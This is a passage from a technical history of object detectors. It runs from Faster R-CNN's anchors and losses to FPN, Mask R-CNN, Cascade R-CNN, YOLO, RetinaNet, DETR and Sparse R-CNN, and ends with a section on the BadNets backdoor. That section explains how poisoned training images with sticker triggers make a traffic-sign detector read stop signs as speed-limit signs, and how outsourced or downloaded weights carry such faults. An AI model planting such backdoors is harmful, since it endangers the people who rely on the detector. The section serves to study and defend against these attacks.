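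- Training ignores all other anchors.

The second rule matters for small objects. A 30-by-30-pixel traffic sign fills only 5% of the smallest square anchor, so no anchor comes near the 0.7 threshold. Without this rule, the RPN would have no positive example of the sign.

Suppose a square anchor of 128 by 128 pixels is centred at (300, 200), and an annotated car's box, 160 pixels wide and 128 high, is centred at (316, 192). The anchor runs from 236 to 364 horizontally and from 136 to 264 vertically. The car's box runs from 236 to 396 and from 128 to 256. The anchor and the box share 128 × 120 = 15,360 pixels and together cover 16,384 + 20,480 − 15,360 = 21,504, so their IoU is 0.71 and the anchor is positive.

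A positive anchor also needs target values for its four offsets:

- horizontal shift = (316 − 300) / 128 = 0.125
- vertical shift = (192 − 200) / 128 = −0.0625
- width = log(160 / 128) = log 1.25 = 0.223
- height = log(128 / 128) = 0

If the RPN predicts these numbers, the corrected anchor matches the car's box. The same anchor one position to the left, 16 pixels away, has an IoU of 0.57 with the car, so training ignores it. The anchor four positions to the left has an IoU of 0.26 and is labeled negative, although nearly half of it shows the car. The labels depend entirely on the annotated boxes, so later attacks on detectors can work by moving or deleting those boxes.

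Training ignores anchors that extend beyond the edge of the image. This removes many of the large anchors and leaves about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 in a typical image. When Ren's team included the anchors that cross the edge, training failed to converge because they produced large errors that the network could hardly correct.

### The loss and the sample of anchors

The RPN's loss has a part for the object score and a part for the box, like Fast R-CNN's:

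L = (1 / N_cls) · Σ L_cls(pᵢ, pᵢ\*) + λ · (1 / N_reg) · Σ pᵢ\* · L_reg(tᵢ, tᵢ\*)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that anchor i contains an object, and pᵢ\* is its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. L_reg applies Fast R-CNN's smooth L1 function to the differences between the four offsets tᵢ and their targets tᵢ\*. The factor pᵢ\* makes the box term zero for negative anchors.

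Suppose that early in training the RPN gives the anchor on the car a probability of 0.5 and predicts no correction. L_cls is −log 0.5 = 0.69. L_reg is half the sum of the squared errors, 0.5 × (0.0156 + 0.0039 + 0.0498) = 0.035.

Ren's team set N_cls to 256, the number of anchors in a sample, and N_reg to about 2,400, the number of positions. With λ = 10, the two parts have almost equal weight, 1/256 and 1/240. Changing λ made little difference. mAP on VOC 2007 was 68.9% with λ = 1, 69.9% with λ = 10 and 69.1% with λ = 100.

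Each training step samples 256 anchors from a single photograph, at most half of them positive. If there are fewer than 128 positives, negatives fill the remaining places, so a photograph with 12 positives would contribute 244 negatives. Using every anchor would make the negatives dominate the loss even more.

The negatives come from anywhere in the photograph, so an anchor on a car that the annotators missed can become a negative example. This can happen even where Fast R-CNN's minimum IoU would keep that car out of the head's training.

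### One street photograph from start to finish

Suppose a camera takes a street photograph of 1,500 by 900 pixels that shows the car from the example, with a pedestrian partly in front of it. A trained Faster R-CNN with VGG16 processes it as follows:

1. **Resizing.** The photograph shrinks to 1,000 by 600 pixels.
2. **Backbone.** The thirteen convolutional layers of VGG16 compute a feature map of roughly 60 by 40 cells with 512 channels. The RPN and the detection head both use this map.
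3. **RPN.** All 21,600 anchors get an object score and a corrected box. In use, as opposed to training, this includes anchors that cross the edge, and the detector trims their boxes to fit the photograph.
4. **Pruning.** The detector keeps the 6,000 boxes with the highest object scores, removes near-duplicates by NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7, and keeps the best 300 of the rest. The RPN does not distinguish between classes, so a stricter limit could delete the pedestrian's box because it overlaps the car's.
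5. **RoI pooling.** One of the 300 proposals fits the car closely. It is 160 by 128 pixels, or about 10 by 8 cells on the feature map, and pooling reduces it to 7 by 7 cells.
6. **Detection head.** The fully connected layers give this proposal a probability for each of the twenty VOC classes and for background, plus a box correction for each class. Say it gets 0.93 for "car". Most of the other proposals show road or buildings and get high probabilities for background.
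7. **Final NMS.** Several proposals around the car have produced good "car" boxes. NMS, which now runs separately for each class, keeps the one with the highest score. The pedestrian's box survives because it belongs to a different class.

The detector outputs two boxes, with coordinates scaled back to the original photograph. The confidence of 0.93 comes from the detection head alone. The RPN's object score only determines which boxes reach the detection head.

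The numbers in step 4 come from *An Implementation of Faster RCNN with Study for Region Sampling* (2017), in which Chen and Gupta rebuilt the detector in different software and tested its parts. The original detector also discarded proposals less than 16 pixels wide or high. When Chen and Gupta left this filter out, AP for small objects on COCO rose from 10.5% to 11.8%, and overall AP rose from 26.0% to 26.5%.

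They also found that the detector does not need NMS in step 4. Passing the best 5,000 boxes straight to the head gave 71.2% mAP on VOC 2007, compared with 70.9% for the usual procedure, but left the head with far more regions to process. NMS was more useful during training. On COCO, detectors trained without it reached 23.2% AP, compared with 26.9% for those trained with it and tested the same way. Chen and Gupta's explanation is that large boxes overlap more often, so NMS removes more of them and shifts the training examples towards small regions. In support of this, a sampling rule that directly favoured small regions recovered part of the difference.

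### Training two networks that share a backbone

The RPN and the detection head use the same convolutional layers but learn different tasks, and training each separately would change those layers in different ways. Ren's team solved this by alternating between them. The page for their code, Ren, He and colleagues, in *faster rcnn*, lists four steps:

1. Train the RPN, starting from a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet.
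2. Train a Fast R-CNN detector on the RPN's proposals, starting from a fresh copy of the pre-trained backbone.
3. Freeze the detector's convolutional layers and train the RPN's own layers again on top of them.
4. Keep the convolutional layers frozen and train the detection head again on the new proposals.

Training uses two different backbones through step 2 and only one from step 3 onwards. The whole procedure took about two days on one GPU with VGG16, and about 12 hours with ZF, a smaller network by Zeiler and Fergus with five convolutional layers.

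Joint training is simpler. Each step computes the proposals, passes them to the detection head and adds the RPN's loss to the head's, so both losses update the shared layers. The method is approximate because the head's loss also depends on the positions of the proposals, which the RPN predicts. Joint training treats these positions as fixed, so the head's loss never directly corrects the RPN.

This shortcut does not seem to reduce accuracy. A second version of the code by Ren, He and colleagues offers joint training that is about 1.5 times faster than alternating training, with similar accuracy. Chen and Gupta ran that code and got 70.0% mAP on VOC 2007, compared with 69.9% for the alternating version. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presented joint training simply as part of how Faster R-CNN works.

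During training, the head learns from samples drawn from about 2,000 proposals per photograph, whereas in use it receives 300. The original code also added the annotated boxes to these proposals, so that every annotated object had at least one well-placed proposal. Chen and Gupta left the annotated boxes out, because they don't exist when the detector is in use, and saw no effect on accuracy.

### How good are the learned proposals?

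Ren's team tested the RPN's parts with the ZF network on VOC 2007. To judge the proposals separately from the training of the head, they trained a Fast R-CNN on selective search and changed only the proposals that it received in testing:

| Proposals in testing | mAP |
|---|---|
| 2,000 from selective search | 58.7% |
| 300 from the RPN | 56.8% |
| 100 from the RPN | 55.1% |
| 6,000 from the RPN, without NMS | 55.2% |
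| 1,000 from the RPN, chosen at random | 55.8% |
| 300 from the RPN, chosen at random | 51.4% |
| 100 from the RPN, chosen at random | 44.6% |
| 300 from the RPN, without box corrections | 52.1% |

Choosing proposals at random instead of by object score makes little difference with 1,000 proposals, since even a random selection usually includes a usable box for each object. With 100 proposals, it lowers accuracy by more than 10 points. Removing the box corrections lowers accuracy by nearly 5 points with 300 proposals, so the anchors alone are too crude to serve as proposals.

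Selective search does best in this table, but it had an advantage because the head was trained on its proposals. A detector trained on RPN proposals also scored 58.7%, using only 300 proposals at test time. When the two networks also shared a backbone, mAP rose to 59.9%. Ren's team attributed the extra 1.2 points to better proposals from layers already trained to detect objects.

Differences this small need some caution because training involves chance. Ren and colleagues trained the shared ZF detector five times and got scores between 59.5% and 60.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. A gain of 1.2 points is about three times that, so it is probably real. The gain with VGG16 was similar, from 68.5% to 69.9%.

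The choice of nine anchors has weaker support. With VGG16, a single anchor per position gave 65.8% or 66.7%, depending on its size. Square anchors in three sizes gave 69.8%, and adding wide and tall anchors in each size gave 69.9%. Using several sizes clearly helps, but the wide and tall shapes add nothing measurable on VOC 2007. Ren's team kept them anyway to make the system more flexible.

The Faster R-CNN paper also compared proposals with a sliding window, as Girshick had done for Fast R-CNN. A one-stage detector that classified about 20,000 regularly spaced boxes scored 53.8%, and processing the image at five scales raised this only to 53.9%. The two-stage version with separate backbones scored 58.7%. This was a second network on which proposals beat dense boxes by about 5 points. But the one-stage detector was a modified Fast R-CNN, and its training had not been designed for so many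 background boxes.

Using 300 proposals is a compromise between speed and accuracy, and later work found that fewer can suffice. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) tested Faster R-CNN with a much larger backbone, Inception ResNet, whose detection head requires a lot of computation. The model reached 35.4% mAP with 300 proposals and 29% with 10. With 50, it kept 96% of the accuracy it had with 300 and ran three times faster.

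### Results on PASCAL VOC and COCO

With VGG16, Faster R-CNN beat Fast R-CNN on every test that Ren's team reported, although it used 300 proposals per image and Fast R-CNN used 2,000:

| Test | Training images | Fast R-CNN | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | VOC 2007 | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| VOC 2007 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| VOC 2012 | VOC 2012 | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| VOC 2012 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 68.4% | 70.4% |
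| COCO, IoU threshold of 0.5 | COCO | 39.3% | 42.1% |
| COCO, average over ten thresholds | COCO | 19.3% | 21.5% |

The learned proposals add 1 to 3 points, less than some other changes. Training on COCO images as well as VOC raised the VOC 2007 score from 73.2% to 78.8%. Replacing VGG16 with ResNet-101, a 101-layer network that Kaiming He and colleagues published later in 2015, raised the score on the COCO validation images from 21.2% to 27.2%. The winning entry in that year's COCO detection contest was based on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. Faster R-CNN's lasting advantage over Fast R-CNN was that better backbones also improved the proposals, which was impossible with selective search.

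Ren's team made two changes for COCO. They added a smaller anchor size, 64² pixels, bringing the total to twelve anchors per position. They also removed Fast R-CNN's lower IoU limit of 0.1 for background regions, so the detection head could also learn from areas such as empty sky and road. Removing this limit improved results on COCO at the 0.5 threshold but made almost no difference on VOC.

Developer software has adopted much of this design. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *FasterRCNN* documentation uses the same anchor thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, nine anchors per position and cells 16 pixels apart. The head's overlap range for background regions also starts at zero, as in the COCO version, so an unannotated object anywhere in the photograph can serve as a background example for the head as well as for the RPN.

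### Five images per second

Ren's team also timed the two systems with VGG16 on the same GPU, with selective search on a CPU:

| Time per image | Fast R-CNN with selective search | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 146 ms | 141 ms |
| Proposals | 1,510 ms | 10 ms |
| NMS, pooling and detection head | 174 ms | 47 ms |
| Total | 1,830 ms | 198 ms |

In their survey *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) single out the fall in proposal time from 1,510 to 10 milliseconds. The 10 milliseconds cover only the RPN's own layers, since the backbone has to run anyway. The detection head also became much faster because it processed 300 regions instead of 2,000. Total time fell by a factor of about nine.

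With the VGG16 network, Faster R-CNN took 198 milliseconds per image, or about five images per second. A video camera typically records 25 or 30 frames per second, so the detector could examine about one frame in five or six. With the smaller ZF network, it processed 17 images per second, but its mAP fell from 69.9% to 59.9%. On a Titan X, a newer and faster GPU, Ren and colleagues measured 151 milliseconds per image with VGG16.

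Faster R-CNN still detected small objects poorly. Chen and Gupta tested the COCO model that Ren's team had released and found an AP of 38.2% for large objects but only 7.4% for small ones. One likely cause is the feature map, whose cells are 16 pixels apart. A 32-by-32-pixel object in the resized photograph covers only about two cells in each direction, which RoI pooling has to stretch over its 7-by-7 grid. Feature pyramids, which supply more detailed maps for small objects, were among the first major improvements to follow.

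## 2016 to 2026: later region-based detectors and their competitors

Faster R-CNN missed many small objects, often drew loose boxes and was too slow for real-time video. From 2016 onwards, some researchers improved accuracy within the two-stage design. Others dropped the proposal stage to gain speed, and later designs dropped anchors and NMS as well. Unless stated otherwise, accuracy figures in this section are COCO's average over ten IoU thresholds. They date from 2015 to 2020, so they show how much each change helped at the time but are a poor guide to how detectors rank in 2026.

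### Feature pyramids for small objects

A convolutional network computes several feature maps on the way to its last one. In a ResNet, the cells of these maps are 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. The fine maps show precisely where an edge lies but contain only simple features. The coarse maps contain features that can identify a dog but place it only roughly. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, combined the maps so that every level has both kinds of information. A feature pyramid network (FPN) works from coarse to fine:

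1. Take the coarsest map and double its resolution by copying each cell into four.
2. Add the backbone's own map of that resolution, after a small convolution has given both maps 256 channels.
3. Repeat with the result until the map with cells 4 pixels apart is complete.

The RPN then runs on every level with the same weights. It needs only one anchor size per level, from 32² pixels on the finest map to 512² on an extra coarse one. The detection head takes each RoI from a level that suits its size:

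level = ⌊4 + log₂(√(width × height) / 224)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the cells of level k are 2ᵏ pixels apart. A region of 64 by 64 pixels gives 4 + log₂(64 / 224) = 2.19, which rounds down to level 2, where the region covers 16 by 16 cells. On Faster R-CNN's single map it would cover only 4 by 4 cells.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, FPN raised Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) from 31.6% to 33.9%. AP for small objects rose from 13.2% to 17.8%, while AP for large ones fell slightly, from 47.1% to 45.8%. When Lin and colleagues used the new proposals with the old detection head, AP for small objects was 15.7%, so better proposals account for a little over half of the small-object gain. Time per image fell from 0.32 to 0.148 seconds because FPN allowed a much lighter head.

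The fine maps are much less useful without information from the coarse ones. On a fixed set of proposals, removing the coarse-to-fine path lowered AP from 33.9% to 24.9%.

Tuning raised the score more than FPN did. An earlier Faster R-CNN with the same backbone scored 26.3%. Larger input images, more RoIs per training image, an extra anchor size and more proposals raised this to 31.6%, and FPN then added 2.3 points. Comparisons between detectors from different papers often contain hidden differences like these.

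### Mask R-CNN and RoIAlign

Instance segmentation marks the exact pixels of each object, without the background that a bounding box includes, and separates overlapping objects such as two cars. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) added instance segmentation to Faster R-CNN as a third output, alongside the class and the box. For each RoI, a small convolutional network predicts a mask, a grid of values that show which parts of the region belong to the object.

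The masks were poor at first because RoI pooling rounds coordinates to whole cells. For example, if a proposal's left and right edges are at pixels 250 and 362, and the feature map's cells are 16 pixels apart, the exact positions on the map are 250 / 16 = 15.625 and 362 / 16 = 22.625. RoI pooling rounds these to 16 and 23, which correspond to pixels 256 and 368, so the features come from a region 6 pixels too far to the right.

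RoIAlign keeps 15.625 and 22.625 unrounded and divides the distance between them into seven bins, each one cell wide. It samples four points in each bin, two across and two down, and averages their values. In the first bin, the points have horizontal coordinates 15.875 and 16.375. The value at a point between cells is a weighted average of the neighbouring cells' values, a method called bilinear interpolation. If cells 15 and 16 in a row contain 0.2 and 0.6, the value at 15.875 in that row is 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.55.

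Rounding also discards information the head uses to correct the box. For example, left edges at pixels 250 and 262 both round to cell 16. If two proposals differ only in this way, the head receives identical features for both, although their left edges need corrections that differ by 12 pixels.

RoIAlign raised mask AP from 26.9% to 30.3% on a feature map with cells 16 pixels apart. An older method that interpolated but still rounded the region's corners reached only 27.2%, so the gain comes from avoiding the rounding. Mask AP rose by 7.3 points and box AP by 5.8 when cells were 32 pixels apart, where rounding shifts regions further.

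He and colleagues also found that training on masks improved box detection. With a ResNet-101 and FPN, box AP was 36.2% in the original FPN work, 37.3% with RoIAlign and 38.2% after training with masks, even though the masks were not used at test time. The first gain, of 1.1 points, may partly reflect other differences in training, since RoIAlign added only 0.5 points of box AP in a direct comparison using FPN. The second gain, of 0.9 points, is between two versions that differ only in the mask branch.

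Mask R-CNN's mask branch predicts a separate mask for every class, and the class output determines which one to use. When the branch instead had to choose one class for each pixel, mask AP fell by 5.5 points. During detection, the branch runs only on the 100 highest-scoring boxes, so it adds about 20% to the computing time. With a small change, the same design can also locate a person's joints.

### Cascade R-CNN and tighter boxes

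The training labels also limit how tight a detector's boxes become. With an IoU limit of 0.5 for object examples, Faster R-CNN's head learns to accept boxes that most people would call wrong. In *Cascade R-CNN*, Cai and Vasconcelos (2017) found that raising the limit to 0.7 made the detector worse. Few RPN proposals are that accurate, so the head gets few positive examples in training and mostly unsuitable proposals in use. When Cai and Vasconcelos added the annotated boxes to the test proposals, the detector trained at 0.7 performed best at almost every IoU threshold.

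Cascade R-CNN uses three heads in a row, trained with minimum IoUs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a positive example. Each head receives the boxes that the previous one has corrected. For instance, a proposal that has an IoU of 0.55 with a car is a positive example for the first head, whose correction might raise the IoU to 0.65. This is enough for the second head, which might raise it to 0.75, enough for the third. The number of positive examples therefore stays roughly constant from head to head even though the minimum rises.

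Cai and Vasconcelos compared this with two simpler ideas, using ResNet-50 and FPN:

| Version | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 34.9% | 57.0% | 7.1% |
| The same head applied three times | 35.4% | 57.2% | 8.1% |
| Three classifiers with different limits, same proposals | 35.4% | 57.3% | 6.9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 38.9% | 57.8% | 15.8% |

The cascade finds hardly any more objects at the loose threshold, but it more than doubles AP at the strict one. Repeating one head helps little, as in the original R-CNN, because corrections learned from loose boxes make tight boxes worse. A cascade with a limit of 0.5 for all three heads scored 37.5%, so most of the gain comes from training separate heads on improved boxes. Raising the limit from head to head adds 1.4 points. A fourth head lowered overall AP slightly.

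With ResNet-101, the cascade raised AP from 38.8% to 42.8% and increased the time per image from 0.115 to 0.14 seconds. It also improved two other kinds of two-stage detector by 2 to 4 points.

### YOLO and SSD skip the proposals

Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN were still too slow for video. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), which Girshick co-wrote, had introduced a one-stage detector, YOLO, in the same summer as Faster R-CNN. YOLO predicts all boxes and classes in a single pass.

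YOLO divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 squares. The square that contains an object's centre detects that object. Each square predicts two boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence score, and one set of class probabilities. For the twenty VOC classes, the output is 7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 1,470 numbers, describing 98 boxes. Because a square can report only one class and at most two objects, YOLO does badly on groups of small objects, such as flocks of birds.

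On VOC 2007, YOLO reached 63.4% mAP at 45 images per second, while Faster R-CNN reached 73.2% at 7. Part of that difference comes from the backbone. With VGG16 in both detectors, YOLO scored 66.4% at 21 images per second, so removing the second stage tripled detection speed and lowered mAP by about 7 points.

The two designs also made different mistakes. Badly placed boxes caused more of YOLO's errors than all other causes combined. Fast R-CNN placed its boxes better, but 13.6% of its top detections showed only background, almost three times YOLO's share. Redmon and colleagues attribute YOLO's lower share to its use of the whole image, since Fast R-CNN judges each region separately. To test whether the errors differed, they used YOLO's predictions to rescore Fast R-CNN's boxes. This raised mAP from 71.8% to 75.0%, whereas combining several versions of Fast R-CNN added at most 0.6 points.

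YOLO also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar images. When Redmon's team tested detectors on people in Picasso paintings, R-CNN's AP for "person" fell from 54.2% on photographs to 10.4% on the paintings, while YOLO's fell from 59.2% to 53.3%. The team attributed R-CNN's drop to selective search, which suits natural photographs. Faster R-CNN does not use selective search, so it may not have this weakness.

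*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a one-stage detector closer to the RPN. It places boxes of fixed shapes, similar to Faster R-CNN's anchors, on several feature maps of different resolutions, but predicts the final classes directly. It does not use the backbone's finest maps. In a comparison by Cai and Vasconcelos, SSD scored 31.2% on COCO overall and 10.2% on small objects, while Faster R-CNN with FPN scored 36.2% and 18.2%.

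### RetinaNet and the problem of easy background

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, argued that one-stage detectors were less accurate mainly because of class imbalance. Their one-stage detector, RetinaNet, examines about 100,000 anchors per image without first filtering them, and perhaps one in a thousand shows an object. A two-stage detector avoids most of this imbalance because the RPN discards most of the background and the head then trains on samples with a fixed share of objects.

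The usual loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. With 100,000 background anchors at p = 0.9 and 100 object anchors at p = 0.1, the background contributes a total loss of 10,536 and the objects only 230, even though each background anchor has a loss of just 0.105. Training would therefore mostly make the network slightly more certain about the background.

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well:

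FL = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 2, the value that worked best, a background anchor's loss is multiplied by 0.1² = 0.01 and an object anchor's by 0.9² = 0.81. The total loss becomes 105 for background anchors and 187 for object anchors. RetinaNet also starts training with each anchor's predicted probability of containing an object set to about 0.01, because otherwise the large number of background anchors made training fail.

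Focal loss raised RetinaNet's AP to 34.0%, from 31.1% with a simpler loss that gave objects and background different fixed weights. With a larger backbone, it reached 36.0%, compared with 32.8% for a method that selects only the hardest examples for training. Focal loss can also give wrong annotations more relative weight in training. If annotators missed a car that the network recognises with a probability of 0.9, the car's anchor is labelled background, and p, the probability the network gives that label, is 0.1. The anchor keeps 81% of its loss, while ordinary background anchors lose nearly all of theirs.

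RetinaNet's best result with ResNet-101 was 39.1%, compared with 36.2% for Faster R-CNN with FPN, though 1.3 points of RetinaNet's score came from longer training and images at varied sizes. At about equal accuracy, RetinaNet took 122 milliseconds per image and Faster R-CNN took 172. Lin and colleagues concluded that a one-stage detector could beat the best two-stage detectors. However, Cai and Vasconcelos soon reached 38.8% with a better implementation of Faster R-CNN, and Lin's team acknowledged after publication that an improved Faster R-CNN was now faster and more accurate than RetinaNet.

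By 2020, with ResNet-50 and the same length of training, Faster R-CNN had a higher average precision than RetinaNet (40.2% versus 38.7%) and ran slightly faster (26 images per second versus 24). Its lead was 3.0 points at an IoU of 0.5 but only 2.3 at the stricter 0.75, so better box placement does not explain it. RetinaNet had largely solved the imbalance problem, but removing the second stage no longer guaranteed higher speed.

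### DETR drops anchors and NMS

Both one-stage and two-stage detectors still needed anchors or similar reference points, IoU thresholds for labelling them, and NMS. DETR, the detection transformer, removed all three. A transformer is a network built on attention, which lets each item in a list draw information from every other item.

In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), a convolutional backbone computes a feature map. A transformer then treats the map's cells as a sequence and relates them to 100 "object queries", which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query produces one box and one class, or "no object". According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the queries encode typical sizes, locations and categories of objects.

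A query has no fixed place in the image, so training needs a way to decide which prediction belongs to which object. DETR compares every prediction with every annotated object and calculates a cost from the errors in class and box. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. Suppose a photograph contains a car and a pedestrian, and three predictions have these costs:

| Prediction | Cost with car | Cost with pedestrian |
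|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The pairing with the lowest total, 1.1, matches A with the car and C with the pedestrian. Prediction B fits the car almost as well as A but remains unmatched, so training pushes it towards "no object" and DETR learns to avoid the duplicate. Faster R-CNN would count both A and B as correct examples of a car, and NMS would have to remove one later.

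DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN on COCO, but it needed 500 epochs, or passes through the training images, where Faster R-CNN needed 36. It was also weak on small objects because it used a coarse feature map, and attention over a finer one would have required far more computation. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) restricted each query's attention to a few points around a reference position. The new detector trained in a tenth of the epochs and performed better than DETR, especially on small objects.

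### Sparse R-CNN and a comparison on equal terms

*Sparse R-CNN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied DETR's one-to-one matching to a region-based detector. It replaced the RPN with 100 boxes learned in training, which start in the same positions for every image and are described by only 400 numbers. Sun's team reasoned that rough first proposals are enough if later steps correct them.

Each box also has a learned list of 256 numbers, its proposal feature. RoIAlign extracts the image features inside the box, and two small convolutions process them. The proposal feature generates the weights of these convolutions, so every box has its own detection head. The corrected box then goes into the next of six rounds, as in a cascade. The final 100 boxes need no NMS.

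Sun and colleagues compared the main designs on COCO with ResNet-50, taking the results for the older detectors from a software library, Detectron2, and from the original papers:

| Detector | Epochs | AP | Small objects | Large objects | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36 | 38.7% | 23.3% | 50.3% | 24 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 36 | 40.2% | 24.2% | 52.0% | 26 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 36 | 44.3% | 26.6% | 57.7% | 19 |
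| DETR | 500 | 42.0% | 20.5% | 61.1% | 28 |
| Deformable DETR | 50 | 43.8% | 26.4% | 58.0% | 19 |
| Sparse R-CNN, 100 boxes | 36 | 42.8% | 26.7% | 57.6% | 23 |
| Sparse R-CNN, 300 boxes | 36 | 45.0% | 26.9% | 59.5% | 22 |

Sparse R-CNN scored 2.6 points higher than Faster R-CNN with the same training schedule. The version with 300 boxes scored 4.8 points higher, but it also trained on randomly cropped images, which makes its narrow lead over Cascade R-CNN hard to interpret. Cascade R-CNN, designed three years earlier, beat both DETR and Deformable DETR overall, although DETR was clearly best on large objects.

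A standard Faster R-CNN therefore trailed the best of these detectors by about 5 points when they used the same backbone. Larger backbones widened the range of scores. Sparse R-CNN reached 51.5% with a bigger network and several altered copies of each test image, and the one-stage detector EfficientDet reached the same score without the copies. Region-based detectors also benefit from such changes. Kaiming He's team kept Mask R-CNN's two-stage design and raised its box AP from 39.6% to 47.3% through longer and joint training, more pre-training data, a deeper backbone and altered copies of the test images.

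### Keeping or replacing a region-based detector in 2026

Publications from 2026 still give region-based detectors a prominent place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Mask R-CNN as one of two dominant approaches to instance segmentation. In *A Study on Real-Time Object Detection Using Deep Learning*, Bose, Bhumireddy and N (2026) call Faster R-CNN a leading choice for high accuracy in autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance. Their survey is unreliable on some details, such as the input size of the original R-CNN, and the results from 2020 already contradict the claim that plain Faster R-CNN leads in accuracy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* favours transformers, citing several performance benefits over convolutional detectors and a much simpler pipeline.

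The argument for replacing region-based detectors is strongest for the plain Faster R-CNN design. Its users have to choose anchor sizes, IoU limits and NMS settings, and a poor choice can lower accuracy by several points. DETR's descendants remove most of these choices and had overtaken Faster R-CNN in accuracy by 2020. Applications that need high frame rates have had one-stage alternatives since 2015, and Bose and colleagues list many later YOLO versions.

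Much of the case against the 2015 Faster R-CNN design does not apply to later region-based detectors. Cascade R-CNN was competitive with the first transformer detectors, and Sparse R-CNN removed anchors and NMS while still classifying features taken from proposed regions. Mask R-CNN suits projects that need outlines or body joints as well as boxes, because it predicts all three in one framework. Developers can also use established software, such as Detectron2 and NVIDIA's tools, to train versions of Faster R-CNN on their own images. A new project that needs only boxes has little reason to choose the 2015 design, but a team with a working region-based system may gain more from a better backbone or longer training than from switching to another type of detector.

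Region-based detectors also adapt well to small datasets. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 2,975 finely annotated training images, Mask R-CNN reached 26.2% mask AP, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method trained on the same annotations. Kaiming He's team raised the score to 32.0% by starting from a model already trained on COCO and training it on Cityscapes for about an hour. The resulting detector depends on COCO's images and annotations as well as those of Cityscapes.

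## 2017: a backdoor planted in a Faster R-CNN traffic-sign detector

A team that builds on someone else's trained detector can inherit a hidden fault, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets*. Their Faster R-CNN classified US traffic signs about as well as one trained without the backdoor, but it classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, credit the study with introducing backdoor attacks to deep learning. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) reported the same traffic-sign results in an expanded journal version of *BadNets*.

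### Three routes into a detector

Developers can lose control over a detector's training in three main ways. They may pay a cloud service to train it, download weights that someone else trained, or do the training themselves on images and annotations from a third party. An attacker has different powers in each case:

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
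| Outsourced training | training data, training settings and final weights | the network's design and a private set of validation images |
| Downloaded weights | all of the original training | retraining for a new task, and the data for it |
| Third-party images or annotations | the data only | the network's design, the loss and the whole training procedure |

BadNets assumed the first two routes. When training is outsourced, the developer sends the data and the network's design to the attacker, who returns trained weights. The attacker may change the training in any way, or set the weights by hand, but cannot alter the design, because the developer would notice. The developer then measures accuracy on validation images that the attacker has never seen, and rejects the network if it falls below a target.

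Gu's team relied mainly on data poisoning, which someone who only supplies data could also do. Li and colleagues therefore count BadNets as a threat on all three routes. This is plausible for the traffic-sign detector, since the description of that attack mentions only altered data. But for some of their simpler test networks, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings, which a data supplier could not do. The developer can also look at a data supplier's altered images and might notice the tampering, a risk that a dishonest cloud service avoids.

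Later papers consider the same routes. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) covers all three and warns that attackers could add a backdoor to a popular model and upload the altered copy to a repository such as Hugging Face or GitHub. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes the third route and an attacker who can change the data freely but does not know the network's design or loss. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds another route, collaborative training, in which many participants train a shared model on data that the coordinator never sees.

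### Stop signs with a sticker

Gu's team used a Faster R-CNN with five convolutional layers and the usual nine anchors per position. Their dataset had 8,612 US road images with annotated boxes, and they grouped the signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. As triggers, they tested a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a sticky note and sat at the bottom of the sign.

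Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by adding altered copies of training images, in which a sign carried the trigger and had the wrong class label. In one version of the attack, the altered images showed stop signs labeled "speed limit". In the other, they showed signs of any class with a random wrong label. Using each of three triggers in both versions produced six backdoored detectors, all with the same design as the detector trained on unaltered images.

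Faster R-CNN trains on these labels as it would on any others. Suppose the detection head gives a stop sign with a sticker a probability of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit". The class part of the loss would be −log 0.9 = 0.105 with the correct label, but it is −log 0.05 = 3.00 with the false one, so training pushes the network strongly towards "speed limit". Ordinary stop signs in the same dataset still push it towards "stop". The sticker distinguishes the two groups, so the network can reduce its loss on both by learning to recognise it. The boxes in the annotations remain correct, and the RPN, which doesn't use the class labels, can learn from them as usual.

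### What the averages hide

Gu's team measured classification accuracy instead of mAP. These are their results for the attack on stop signs:

| | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
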